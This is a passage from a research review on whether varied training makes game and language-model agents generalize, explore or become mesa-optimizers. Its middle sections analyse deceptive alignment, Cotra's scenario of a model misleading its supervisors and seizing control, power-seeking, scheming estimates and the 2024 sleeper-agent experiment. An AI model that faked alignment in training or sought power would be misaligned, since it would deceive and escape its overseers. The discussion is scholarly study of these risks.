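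Cotra uses text prediction to explain why variety should produce general understanding. A model that predicts only one newspaper's wedding announcements can memorize them, and a model that predicts many kinds of text only roughly can rely on crude statistics about language. Neither method is enough for a model that must predict many kinds of text very accurately, so training pushes it to learn principles such as how causes lead to effects. She contrasts language models with OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft and arguably memorized many specific sequences of moves.

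The game experiments support this step fairly well. In Procgen, agents stopped relying on memorization once they had trained on enough levels, and AdA scored higher on new tasks when it trained on the larger pool. But Cotra's argument depends on high accuracy as well as variety, and many broadly trained agents were not accurate enough. Gato played Atari far worse on average than the specialists it copied, so its poor transfer to boxing does not refute her argument.

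Kokotajlo called the XLand agents "the GPT-1 of agent AGI", comparing them to the small language model that OpenAI released in 2018, two years before the far more capable GPT-3. He thought the agents followed simple general strategies and were not smart, but that larger networks with longer and more varied training would get steadily better at those strategies. Marius Hobbhahn estimated that the agents had only about 3.5 million weights, so the networks could be made much larger.

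Kokotajlo offered to bet that agents with networks ten times larger, trained ten times longer in a richer version of XLand, would do decently on goals stated in first-order logic, which can express conditions about "all" or "some" objects. A critic was tempted but thought the bet hard to define and impossible to settle unless DeepMind ran the experiment. The critic mainly objected that a test of generalization should count only what is new in a task. The laws of physics were the same in every XLand episode, so handling them in a new task showed nothing about learning.

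AdA is the closest later experiment to the one Kokotajlo proposed. It had about a hundred times as many weights as Hobbhahn's estimate for the 2021 agents, and larger versions did better on new tasks, as Kokotajlo expected. But its goals were simpler than the 2021 agents' goals. The result supports his view that scale would help, but it doesn't show that agents can move on to a new kind of goal.

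Two failures reported by Stooke and colleagues support the critic. In one hand-written task, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained an inescapable pit, and the researchers suggest that the agents assumed they could not get trapped. In another, the agent had to get its co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player was following the agent, so the agent only had to walk there, but it never discovered this because it did not experiment with the co-player's behaviour.

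### From heuristics to search

Hubinger and colleagues focus on optimizers, which they define as systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A collection of heuristics is not enough to meet this definition. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. The network's objective may differ from the reward.

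Their argument that variety favours such networks uses a simple model. Optimization is measured in bits, and each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs, and divide the rest among the N situations. The amount of search that gives the best result is

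x* = the value of x that maximizes (P − f(x))/N + x.

The network can direct all its search at the situation it is in, so x is not divided by N. Suppose that P is 10,000 and that building x bits of search costs x² bits. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
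| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten kinds of situation, search adds almost nothing. With a thousand, training does best to spend its whole budget on search.

The result depends on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. If one policy worked everywhere, training would not have to divide its effort, and the quantity to maximize would be P − f(x) + x. The best x would then be only half a bit, however many situations there were. CoinRun is much closer to this case, because what an agent learned about jumping over obstacles on one level helped on the others. So training on thousands of levels put little pressure on it to search. The number of levels or tasks is therefore a poor guide to the pressure towards search unless we also know how much the tasks have in common.

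Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that a given amount of search is about equally hard to build in any environment. Critics pointed out that a useful searcher needs knowledge about its environment, and that many hard problems become easy once a program can exploit their structure. Search also generalizes well only if the system can work out which actions are available, what they lead to and how good the results are. An agent with a poor model of an unfamiliar world would base its search on wrong predictions.

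Some tasks do seem to require search. For example, suppose a player adds A or B to a string of letters ten times, and after each turn a scrambling function replaces the string with an unpredictable one. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, starts with 1. No rule of thumb helps, because similar strings have unrelated results. A player who picks letters at random wins half the time, while one who can compute the function and test all 1,024 sequences in advance will almost always find a winning one. Procgen and XLand are far more regular, so their agents could do well with heuristics. Defenders of the argument accept that heuristics can do well and claim only that adding search does better.

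### One maze and a short program

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on varied training. Suppose a network receives a map of a maze and must output a path, and it always trains on the same maze. It could store the route, which takes 10,000 bits for a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions, or it could store a general program for finding paths, which might take 2,000 bits. If training favours policies with short descriptions, the network may learn the program, and it will then be able to solve mazes it has never seen.

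This argument is about compression. Varied tasks strengthen it when they differ in detail but share a structure, as chess positions do, because one search method can replace a huge table of moves. Whether it applies to real networks depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions, and the game experiments suggest that this preference is often weak. For example, agents trained on one level of a Zelda-like game did not learn a method that worked on other levels. This test is not decisive, because a network that reacts to each screen may be unable to carry out a long search.

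Hubinger and colleagues discuss several obstacles to a network learning to search. Training changes weights in small steps, so it can find a search procedure only if the partly built versions already improve the score. A penalty on computing time would favour stored answers over search. Memory favours search, because it lets the network spread its calculations over many steps.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes the agents of Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues as the closest existing work to mesa-optimization. Those agents show that training can produce a network that runs its own learning procedure, but they do not show that the network compares possible plans against an explicit objective. A policy can do well on bandits without that comparison by keeping track of which arm has paid more often.

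Ngo and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by using a looser definition, under which a policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. They cite several experiments in which networks trained by reinforcement learning developed parts of this ability. In one, by Guez and colleagues (2019), a network with no built-in planner behaved as though it planned, and solved harder problems than those it was trained on. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks have such goals, but claim that later networks will increasingly have them because planning makes good use of limited data.

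Critics of the original argument doubted that an agent's abilities and its objective would separate so neatly. A trained system might have broad skills that it can apply in new settings without having any single objective, much as people often do not know their ultimate goal. Brown and Young's agents valued colours and shapes to different degrees depending on their training history, which makes them more like such a system than like a planner with one stored objective.

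### Should designers restrict the tasks?

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if variety encourages mesa-optimization, designers could reduce the risk by training many narrow systems instead of one general system. They cite Eric Drexler's proposal to provide general capabilities through a collection of specialized AI services, and say this approach might remain competitive with others.

The Gato results partly support this idea, because specialists and models limited to related tasks often did better than one trained on everything. But as the coin experiment showed, an agent can learn the wrong goal when an important feature never varies during training. Narrow training may therefore reduce the incentive to search while making the learned goal less reliable.

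Hubinger and colleagues also consider the opposite approach, in which an adversary picks training environments from a very wide range. For every wrong objective that training could reach more easily than the right one, the adversary would have to find a situation where the two favour different actions. They argue that the number of these objectives grows exponentially with the length of the right objective's description. A ten-bit objective has about a thousand shorter alternatives, and a twenty-bit one has about a million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later had some success with this kind of training, but in games with one or two obvious proxies.

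### Goals that outlast the episode

An agent whose only goal is to finish the current task has little use for long-term power, so scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the episode. The game experiments give the least support to the claim that agents would have such a goal, because their agents were trained to maximize a return that stopped at the end of the episode or, in the work of Duan and colleagues, at the end of a series of episodes on one task.

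AdA could have planned over several trials, but it showed no sign of giving up early reward for later benefit. An agent can have the memory to act over a longer period without pursuing a goal over that period.

Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage objectives that last beyond a single update of the weights. They think this is most likely when the training set-up requires such objectives, for example when an agent's actions have permanent consequences for later episodes.

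Ngo and colleagues call goals "broadly scoped" if they apply over long periods, at large scales, to many tasks or in unprecedented situations. Such goals could come from training on a very broad range of data, but they think it more likely that a policy will learn a goal in a limited setting and generalize it. For example, OpenAI's language model InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. A goal without restrictions may also be simpler to represent, since "follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions in English until a certain time".

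Ngo's 2020 essays had made a similar point by analogy with people, whose ambitions reach far beyond the small groups in which humans evolved. Human evolution is an example of goals growing in scale, but it is weak evidence about agents trained on games because people also have language, culture and lifetimes of experience.

Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent kept collecting shields in longer episodes, but it did not give up anything early to get more shields later, so its behaviour does not show that it was planning further ahead.

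Training on varied tasks might lead to power-seeking because some connections between reward and features of the environment may hold on almost every task. Ngo and colleagues accept that training on more tasks removes many accidental connections. But many real tasks require resources, so training might keep reinforcing the acquisition of resources until the agent pursues it for its own sake.

The keys-and-chests agent of Langosco and colleagues learned to collect keys because of a narrow feature of the training levels that designers could have varied, so it gives the argument less support than it seems to. Testing the argument would require many different games in which one resource is always useful, followed by a game in which it is not. The XLand games are unsuitable because the object that earned reward kept changing.

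### Why such an agent might behave well in training

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate what they call deceptive alignment with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training lasts two episodes, and three more follow. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the three that follow.

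The agent in the deceptive alignment example in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) knows everything about its situation. More generally, the paper says such an agent must have a goal that extends across updates to its weights, have some understanding that training selects it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. These conditions are demanding. Nothing in XLand, for example, described the training process to the agents.

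Cotra explains how a more capable system could learn about its own training. Her imagined model, Alex, learns to predict text and video and to imitate people, then trains by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, software, games and business advice, with people judging much of its work. Some of the tasks involve machine learning research, and Alex could learn from people's ratings what they like and what they fail to notice. The subject matter of the tasks is important here, because a billion XLand games would not teach an agent that it is a neural network with human supervisors.

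Alex can sometimes earn more reward by misleading people than by being honest, for instance when they are wrong about a fact. Cotra concludes that training would push Alex to look good to its supervisors, and that Alex would try to seize control once it was powerful enough. She considers AI takeover more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training scales far enough, and companies take only basic safety measures. She makes the assumptions about racing and basic safety measures to simplify the discussion, not because she believes them.

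In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent need not come to want reward itself. The CoinRun agent that learned to run right fits his account, and the policy of the 2021 XLand agents did not even receive the reward as an input.

This weakens only part of Cotra's story. She also considers that Alex might end up with a complex mixture of other motives, and argues that most of them would still be easier to satisfy without human control. That depends on how ambitious the motives are, because an agent whose only goal is to reach the right-hand end of a level gains nothing from controlling a company's computers.

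Turner had earlier worked on the best-known formal result about power-seeking. He and his colleagues defined a state's power as the average value an optimal agent could get from it across many possible reward functions, and proved that optimal policies tend to move to high-power states in a wide class of environments, as Ngo and colleagues describe. Suppose one door leads to one room and another leads to three. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to hold the highest reward, the second door is the best choice three times out of four. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and Turner's 2022 essay turned to what training teaches an agent. Broadly trained agents were often far from optimal, so they would not necessarily keep their options open.

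### Carlsmith's estimate and the counting argument

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at roughly 25%, where scheming means performing well in training substantially because doing so helps the model, or other AIs, gain power later. The estimate assumes that the model is somewhat better than humans, coherently goal-directed and aware of its situation, and that its developers used standard methods, with pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback on diverse, long-horizon, real-world tasks. If a particular model had a 40% chance of meeting these conditions, its chance of scheming by this route would be 10%.

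He is concerned mainly because many different goals could lead to scheming. If behaving well in training is a good way to gain power, a model with almost any goal of large enough scale has a reason to behave well. The goals that produce good behaviour without scheming are much more specific.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argued that there are also vastly more ways for a network to fit its training data and fail on new data than to fit both, yet trained networks often generalize well. For example, CoinRun agents trained on many levels did well on new ones, although countless other policies would have done equally well in training and failed on new levels.

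The coin experiment complicates this reply, because the agents' skills generalized but the intended goal did not. Counting possible policies would not have predicted this combination. The result depended on which policies the network learned most easily and which ones performed differently on the training levels. Hubinger and colleagues at least address that question by arguing that some wrong objectives can be described more briefly than the right one.

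Carlsmith himself warns that counting goals can neglect the pressure from training. A schemer has to work out how good behaviour serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to act, which takes effort that an honest model could put into the task. Before a model understands its situation, a long-term goal lowers its reward whenever it leads the model to neglect the current episode, so training pushes against such goals. A schemer that behaves well in training to protect its goal may still lose that goal, because training can keep changing its weights. He thinks shorter tasks could reduce the risk of scheming and more capable models would increase it.

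Since 2022 the evidence in these debates has come increasingly from language models. A revised version of the paper by Ngo and colleagues reports that GPT-4 answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its own architecture and training, whereas tests on earlier models had been inconclusive. GPT-4 also correctly judged whether news articles could have been in its training data. The revision adds a 2024 experiment led by Hubinger, in which researchers trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, using the date to signal which was which. In the largest models, the behaviour often survived later safety training. This supports the claim that deceptive behaviour could persist once it exists. But because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment cannot show that training on varied tasks would produce such behaviour.

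## 2024 to 2025: SIMA and SIMA 2, agents for many video games

Unlike Gato, Google DeepMind's SIMA project used only three-dimensional environments seen through the character's eyes or from over its shoulder. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, trained one agent to follow written instructions, such as "go to your ship", in more than ten of these environments. Some were commercial games, including the Viking survival game Valheim, the space exploration game No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player controls a destructive goat. Others were built for research, including one where the agent builds things from interlocking blocks.

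### Learning from human players

SIMA receives the screen image and an instruction, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal data or to any reward, and the game does not pause while the network computes. Every game uses the same inputs and outputs, so the team can add a new game without redesigning the agent.

Reinforcement learning on the scale of IMPALA was impractical because each copy of a commercial game needs a graphics processor. The team therefore used behaviour cloning on recordings of paid human players. Some played alone, and the team added instructions to the recordings afterwards. Others played in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out.

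SIMA used two pretrained vision models, one trained to match images with text and the other to predict video, and the team trained both further on the games. The parts that handled memory and chose actions started from random weights.

A cloned agent can ignore its instructions and do whatever players usually do in a given scene. To counter this, the team ran the network with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference. If s is the score the network gives an action, the adjusted score is

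s(image, instruction) + λ [ s(image, instruction) − s(image, no instruction) ].

Suppose walking forward scores 3 with or without the instruction "open the map", and the instruction raises the score of the map key from 0.5 to 2.5. Without the adjustment, the agent would most likely walk. With λ at 1, the map key scores 4.5 and walking still scores 3. SIMA did noticeably worse on the research environments without this adjustment.

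The team mostly trained SIMA on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. For longer tasks, a person had to give SIMA the steps one at a time.

### One agent against a specialist for each game

The team tested SIMA on 1,485 tasks in seven environments and compared it with seven specialists. Each specialist had the same design and pretrained vision models as SIMA but learned to act from recordings of a single environment. SIMA performed 67% better than the specialists on average, and significantly better in all seven environments. For example, going from 30% to 50% of tasks completed would be a relative improvement of 67%.

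This result differs from Gato's on Atari, probably because these games have so much in common. In most of them, for example, the left mouse button grabs or uses an object. But SIMA also had more recordings to learn from than any specialist did, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

To test SIMA on unfamiliar games, the team trained more agents, each on all but one environment, and tested each agent in the environment it had missed. These agents almost always beat a version of SIMA that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. Goat Simulator 3 is the cleanest test because the vision models had not trained on its images either. The agent that had never played it did about as well as the specialist, but the team had few recordings of the game, which probably made this specialist easier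 to match.

The two kinds of agent had similar scores but different skills. Those new to a game were better at things that many games require, such as walking down a hill or picking out an object by its colour. The specialists were better at interactions specific to their own game.

SIMA was still far from reliable. On a set of No Man's Sky tasks, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced human players and 11% for the version without instructions.

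The scoring also makes these figures nearly useless as evidence of whether the agent experiments. Judges marked an attempt as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. Some human players failed this way, for instance by opening the starship menu when told to recharge a mining tool. An agent that tried a control to see what it did, as the paddle-nudging policy does in the two-version Breakout, could be marked as failing. Ten-second tasks also leave little time to fail and try something else.

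### Building on Gemini

Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025), in *SIMA 2*, replaced most of this design with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that also processes images. They trained it to write its key presses and mouse movements as text, which a program converts into commands. It can also talk to the user and write out its reasoning before acting.

| Source of training | What it contained | What it was for |
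|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pretraining | text, images and other material, some of it repeated during the game training | language, recognizing objects, reasoning |
| Human play | recordings with instructions, the bulk of the game data | moving, aiming, using menus |
| "Bridge" data | a few good recordings, to which a larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue | connecting words to actions, correcting errors, staying still when finished |
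| Reinforcement learning | tasks in the training games with automatic checks | completing tasks and following instructions more reliably |

Each reinforcement learning task combined a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program that checked the result. The team kept only tasks that a person could complete within the time limit. As in XLand, the agent therefore had little chance to learn to recognise impossible tasks.

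In the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to experienced human players working under the same time limits, some as short as three seconds. It was weaker at combat and gathering resources.

### What came from Gemini and what came from the games

The ability to control a character came from the game training. Without that training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even though the team had worked hard on prompts to get usable commands from the models.

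Much of SIMA 2's reasoning came from Gemini. The game training was in English, but the agent also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese. When told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red house. It understood an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. These are individual demonstrations, so they show that the agent can do these things but not how often it succeeds.

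The game training also weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. The finished agent scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. Bolton and colleagues call the loss minor, which understates the drop in science.

It is harder to tell how much reinforcement learning added beyond training on human play. The published game results compare the finished SIMA 2 with SIMA, which had a different base model, different data and no reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of any one change. No version of SIMA 2 was trained on fewer games to measure the effect of training on many.

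### Games and worlds it had not trained on

The team held out two games, ASKA and Minecraft, for a scored test. ASKA is a Viking village game that became available only in June 2024. The Minecraft test had 50 types of task, with 15 starting worlds for each. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA's on both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 types of task, while SIMA did so on only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

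The agent's game training did not include Minecraft, but Gemini's training data included a great deal of text and images about it. The agent's success there partly reflects this prior knowledge, such as what coal or a zombie looks like. ASKA is a better test of unfamiliar material, though it shares many activities with Valheim, one of the training games.

People who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks on their first attempts. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human newcomer but warns against overinterpreting the comparison, because the failures differed. People more often ran out of time, while the agents failed because they explored poorly. The team did not count these failures, but the observation does not support the idea that training on many games made the agent a good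 explorer.

SIMA 2 also acted in worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that produces an interactive scene from a description. The agent could walk to named places in realistic streets and landscapes, although it had trained only in games and research environments. In the adventure game The Gunk, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions. It worked out how to use an unfamiliar suction tool from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen, without needing to experiment.

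One demonstration did involve acting to gain information. A person thought of an object in the game world, and SIMA 2 had to identify it by exploring and asking yes-or-no questions. It used the answers to decide what to look at and ask next, and found the object. But because a separate Gemini Pro model was directing SIMA 2 and the rules required questions, the strategy more likely came from the language model than from learning through gameplay.

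### Practice without human recordings

The team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without any human recordings of the game. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the video and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 trained on these scored attempts, and the cycle repeated.

SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. The same Gemini model supplied the training signal and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model rewards. In a separate, more convincing test, a person gave instructions to an agent that had practised on tasks chosen by Gemini. The agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further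 than the original SIMA 2.

In Genie 3, the agent practised in generated towns and then attempted tasks in generated natural landscapes. Its scores rose on most of the new tasks, which mainly involved finding things and walking to them.

This trial and error happens between rounds of training, as with the hide-and-seek agents, whereas AdA's happened within an episode. The scoring model gave lower scores for unnecessary actions, which encourages an agent to go straight for the goal instead of testing what things do. SIMA 2's short memory, which the team lists as a limitation, also restricts what it could learn within an episode.

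### Does reinforcement learning teach recovery from mistakes?

In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), Szot, Mazoure and colleagues at Apple and Georgia Tech measured the gain from adding reinforcement learning to imitation, which SIMA 2's published results leave out. They first trained a pretrained text-and-image model on 2.2 million recordings of successful attempts, covering robot arms, household robots, Procgen, Atari and Android phones. They report that an agent trained this way "rarely exhibits robustness to mistakes". They attribute this to the recordings, which seldom show a recovery from a mistake, so one small error tends to lead to another.

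They then continued the supervised training while adding reinforcement learning with PPO on three groups of tasks. They used PopArt to balance the rewards, as Hessel and colleagues had on DMLab-30. The resulting agent was the Generalist Embodied Agent, or GEA. In the table, the Procgen figures are percentages of an expert's score, and the household-task figures are success rates.

| Tasks | Supervised training only | With reinforcement learning |
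|---|---|---|
| Picking up a named object in a house | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Procgen, all 16 games | 36.1% | 44.0% |
| Rearranging a house from instructions | 15.5% | 50.0% |
| Other tasks, without reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 70.5% |

The gains are large, but they are gains in success rate, which could come from recovering from mistakes or from making fewer of them. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that causes it to fail unless it recovers. If it never recovers, it succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. If it learns to recover from half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The rate is the same if it instead learns to make half as many mistakes and never recovers from any.

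In the picking task, an attempt ended if the agent dropped the object, picked up the wrong one or collided too much with the furniture, so part of the improvement must have come from avoiding errors rather than recovering from them. The agent could still recover from a missed grasp, but Szot and colleagues did not count how often it did. In the rearranging task, they also extended the agent's memory from three images to 16 during reinforcement learning, because the agent has to search for objects. The longer memory may explain some of the rise from 15.5% to 50%.

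Another experiment shows that live practice was important. Reinforcement learning in the simulator raised a smaller model's success on the picking task from 57% to 83%. Training the model on 10,000 of its own successful attempts lowered its score, as did reinforcement learning on a fixed set of 10,000 recorded attempts that included failures. This fits the explanation that an agent must face the consequences of its current mistakes to learn from them.

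The average score on tasks outside the practice set hardly changed, and the Atari score fell from 40.3 to 32.7. This suggests that practice did not teach a general habit of recovering from mistakes, which should have improved those tasks too. But the agent practised on only three groups of tasks for about a day, so the result is weak evidence about what much broader practice would do.

Szot and colleagues also compared training on all kinds of task with training on one kind. Training on all kinds raised the success rate on one set of robot-arm tasks from 35.5% to 48%. On the other four sets the gain was under 3 percentage points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs.

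### Successors in 2026

Some researchers have continued to use imitation, on a larger scale. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained by behaviour cloning on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games it had not trained on, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) proposes having a coding agent write the games, along with the tasks, the programs that check them and scripted players to imitate. This could supply varied training without relying on commercial games, where rewards and recordings are hard to obtain.

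General-purpose language models can now also play long games without imitating human players' key presses. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, four Gemini 4 Argon agents, which controlled their characters by writing code, defeated Minecraft's final boss in October 2026 after about 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

The Gemini agents' Minecraft run looks much more like persistence than anything SIMA did in ten seconds. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* describes hours of failed attempts before the agents destroyed the crystals that kept healing the dragon. But it was a single run on the easy setting, and the software gave the agents structured information about the world that human players do not get. The agents also had one fixed goal and no reason to give up, so the run does not show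 whether they would have stopped if the dragon had been impossible to beat.

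## 2024 to 2026: whether varied training teaches language-model agents to experiment

SIMA 2 began as a language model, so some of its habits could have come from Gemini's pretraining instead of its training on games. The same uncertainty applies to every language-model agent, meaning a model first trained to predict text, then trained and equipped to act over many steps with tools. Observing that such an agent experiments therefore doesn't by itself show that varied training taught it to.

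### How the two kinds of training differ

| | Agents trained from scratch on games | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | a model that can already imitate human writing |
| Goal | a reward in code, sometimes with a coded description | an instruction in ordinary language |
| Variety | up to billions of generated tasks in one physics | from one to about 2,000 environments, many of them unlike each other |
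| Feedback | AdA saw its reward, but the 2021 XLand policy did not | usually a text message about what happened |

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so an agent can learn only from behaviour that it sometimes produces. If a useful experiment takes five particular actions in a row, and the agent has ten actions to choose from at each step, a network with random weights performs the experiment about once in 100,000 tries. A model trained on many accounts of people repairing machines or playing guessing games might perform it once in 20 tries, which would give a batch of 20 tries a 64% chance of including it at least once.

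A language model should therefore need much less training before it experiments, and it may experiment in settings unlike its training tasks. But written accounts often leave out the failed attempts, as the filtered recordings used for Gato did, so a model may have learned more about the method that worked than about the search that led to it.

The form of the goal also matters. The CoinRun agents had to infer their goal from the reward, and the XLand agents could read only goals built from a fixed list of statements. A language model can read "find out which arm pays best" in a game it has never played, so it should handle new kinds of goal better. The instruction may also account for some of the experimenting, because a model that is told the arms differ and the number of pulls is limited already knows there is something to find out.

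In XLand, whatever an agent learned about moving and lifting helped on every test task. A bandit problem and a game of twenty questions share no objects or movements, so if training on one improves performance on the other, the agent must have learned either a general strategy, such as choosing the question that rules out the most possibilities, or something mundane, such as giving answers in the required format. Transfer between such different environments should therefore be smaller than transfer within XLand, but it is stronger evidence of general habits once researchers have ruled out the mundane explanations.

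Feedback in words can carry more information than a number. For example, "That letter is in the word, but in another place" shows a player what to change. But an agent that learns only at the end that it failed can use that information only on another attempt, so agents that get several linked attempts should have more reason to experiment than agents that get one.

### Exploration without further training

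The first prediction, that pretraining already supplies some ability to experiment, can be tested without training a model. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave bandit problems to the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main problem, the best of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. Before each of 100 pulls, the model received a description of the problem and the results so far.

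A player who tries each arm once and then never explores, always pulling the arm with the highest average reward, does badly here. The best arm gives no reward on its first pull with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first pull with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. Both happen about 35% of the time, and the player then never pulls the best arm again, because its average stays at zero while some other arm's average is always higher.

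GPT-4 often failed in a similar way. With the plainest prompt, it dropped the best arm early and never returned to it in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 pulls long. The researchers called this a suffix failure. Longer runs would not help, because the model no longer collects the information that would correct its mistake.

They also tried prompts that hinted at the need to explore, summarized the results for each arm, asked the model to reason first, or let it answer with a probability for each arm. In the main test, they ran GPT-4 ten times with each of ten combinations. With seven of them, the model never pulled the best arm during the second half of the game in 20% to 70% of runs. With two others, it kept spreading its pulls almost evenly across the arms. Only one combination worked, and it included the hint, the summary and a repeated request to reason.

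That success held up in a larger test with 40 runs of 200 pulls, where the model neglected the best arm in the second half of only 3% of runs. When the researchers replaced the summary with a plain list of past results, the figure rose to 12%. Some of the failures may have come from difficulty keeping track of past results rather than a tendency not to explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that more complex problems, where the summary is hard to write, may require further training.

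GPT-4 did well with most of the prompts on an easier problem, with four arms and payout probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. But it mostly pulled whichever arm looked best so far. That is usually enough when the arms differ so much, so a good score on an easy bandit is weak evidence of exploration.

These results suggest that GPT-4 had some ability to explore without training on such tasks, but explored reliably only with one elaborate prompt. The tests used models from 2023, so the results may not apply to later ones.

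### Training on ten kinds of text game

If a model can explore but rarely does, training on varied tasks might make it explore more often. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with about eight billion weights, and ten groups of text games. In twenty questions, the agent identifies a secret topic by asking yes-or-no questions. In Mastermind, it works out a four-digit code from feedback on its guesses. Other groups included Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, murder mysteries and a bandit problem.

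The team did not use reinforcement learning in live games. For most tasks, the model made 20 attempts with its randomness turned up, so that the attempts varied. The team picked the best attempt, meaning one that succeeded in the fewest turns, and paired it with a randomly chosen worse one. They first trained the model to reproduce the winning attempts. They then continued this training while also increasing the average of

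ln σ( β [ ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here w is the better attempt and l the worse one, π is the probability the current model gives to the agent's moves in an attempt, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave them. The constant β sets how strongly changes in probability affect σ. At first, σ is 0.5 because the two models are the same. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better attempt and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes ln 4 and σ rises to 0.8.

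The model generated all of these attempts, so the method selects among strategies the model already produces. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method would work less well if the starting model did not show good behaviour within a reasonable number of attempts.

Training on about 22,500 examples from all ten groups raised the model's average success rate by 47% relative to its starting level. The tests on unseen groups are more informative. Training on the other nine groups raised success on the bandit problem from 42.25% to 62.25%. The team repeated this leave-one-out test on several other groups, and scores improved on each one they show, though only slightly on Mastermind.

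The bandit result is real transfer between unlike games, but it is limited evidence of experimentation. The agent had 20 pulls and then had to name the best arm. Only that answer counted, so the agent never had to give up reward for information, as Wang and colleagues' agents did when they pulled the eleventh arm. The bandit test was also a single task. In games with a programmed checker, including the bandit, the team counted an answer in the wrong format as a failure, so some of the 20-point gain could come from following the format more reliably.

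The trained model also solved tasks in fewer turns, as would be expected if it asked better questions. But the team had selected for short attempts, so training may also have taught the model to guess sooner. They compared sample games of twenty questions and Wordle and found the trained model's moves generally more sensible, though they observed this only in selected games and did not measure it.

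A curriculum mattered much less here than in XLand, where AdA did far worse without one. In twenty questions, the team compared choosing training topics at random with favouring groups of topics where the model's results varied most relative to their average. After three rounds, the curriculum beat random choice by only 1.4% in average success. The difference from XLand fits the first prediction, because a model that can already play twenty questions will produce some useful attempts on most topics. But the test covered only one game and three rounds, so it does not show that curricula are unimportant for language models.

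### Learning from failed attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes LaMer, a method that links three attempts at the same task, whereas each attempt in the games of Tajwar and colleagues was independent. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, then starts again from the same position with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. Training rewards the reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

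LaMer carries credit from later attempts back to earlier ones. If gₘ is the return from attempt m, counted from its start, the return for an action in attempt n is

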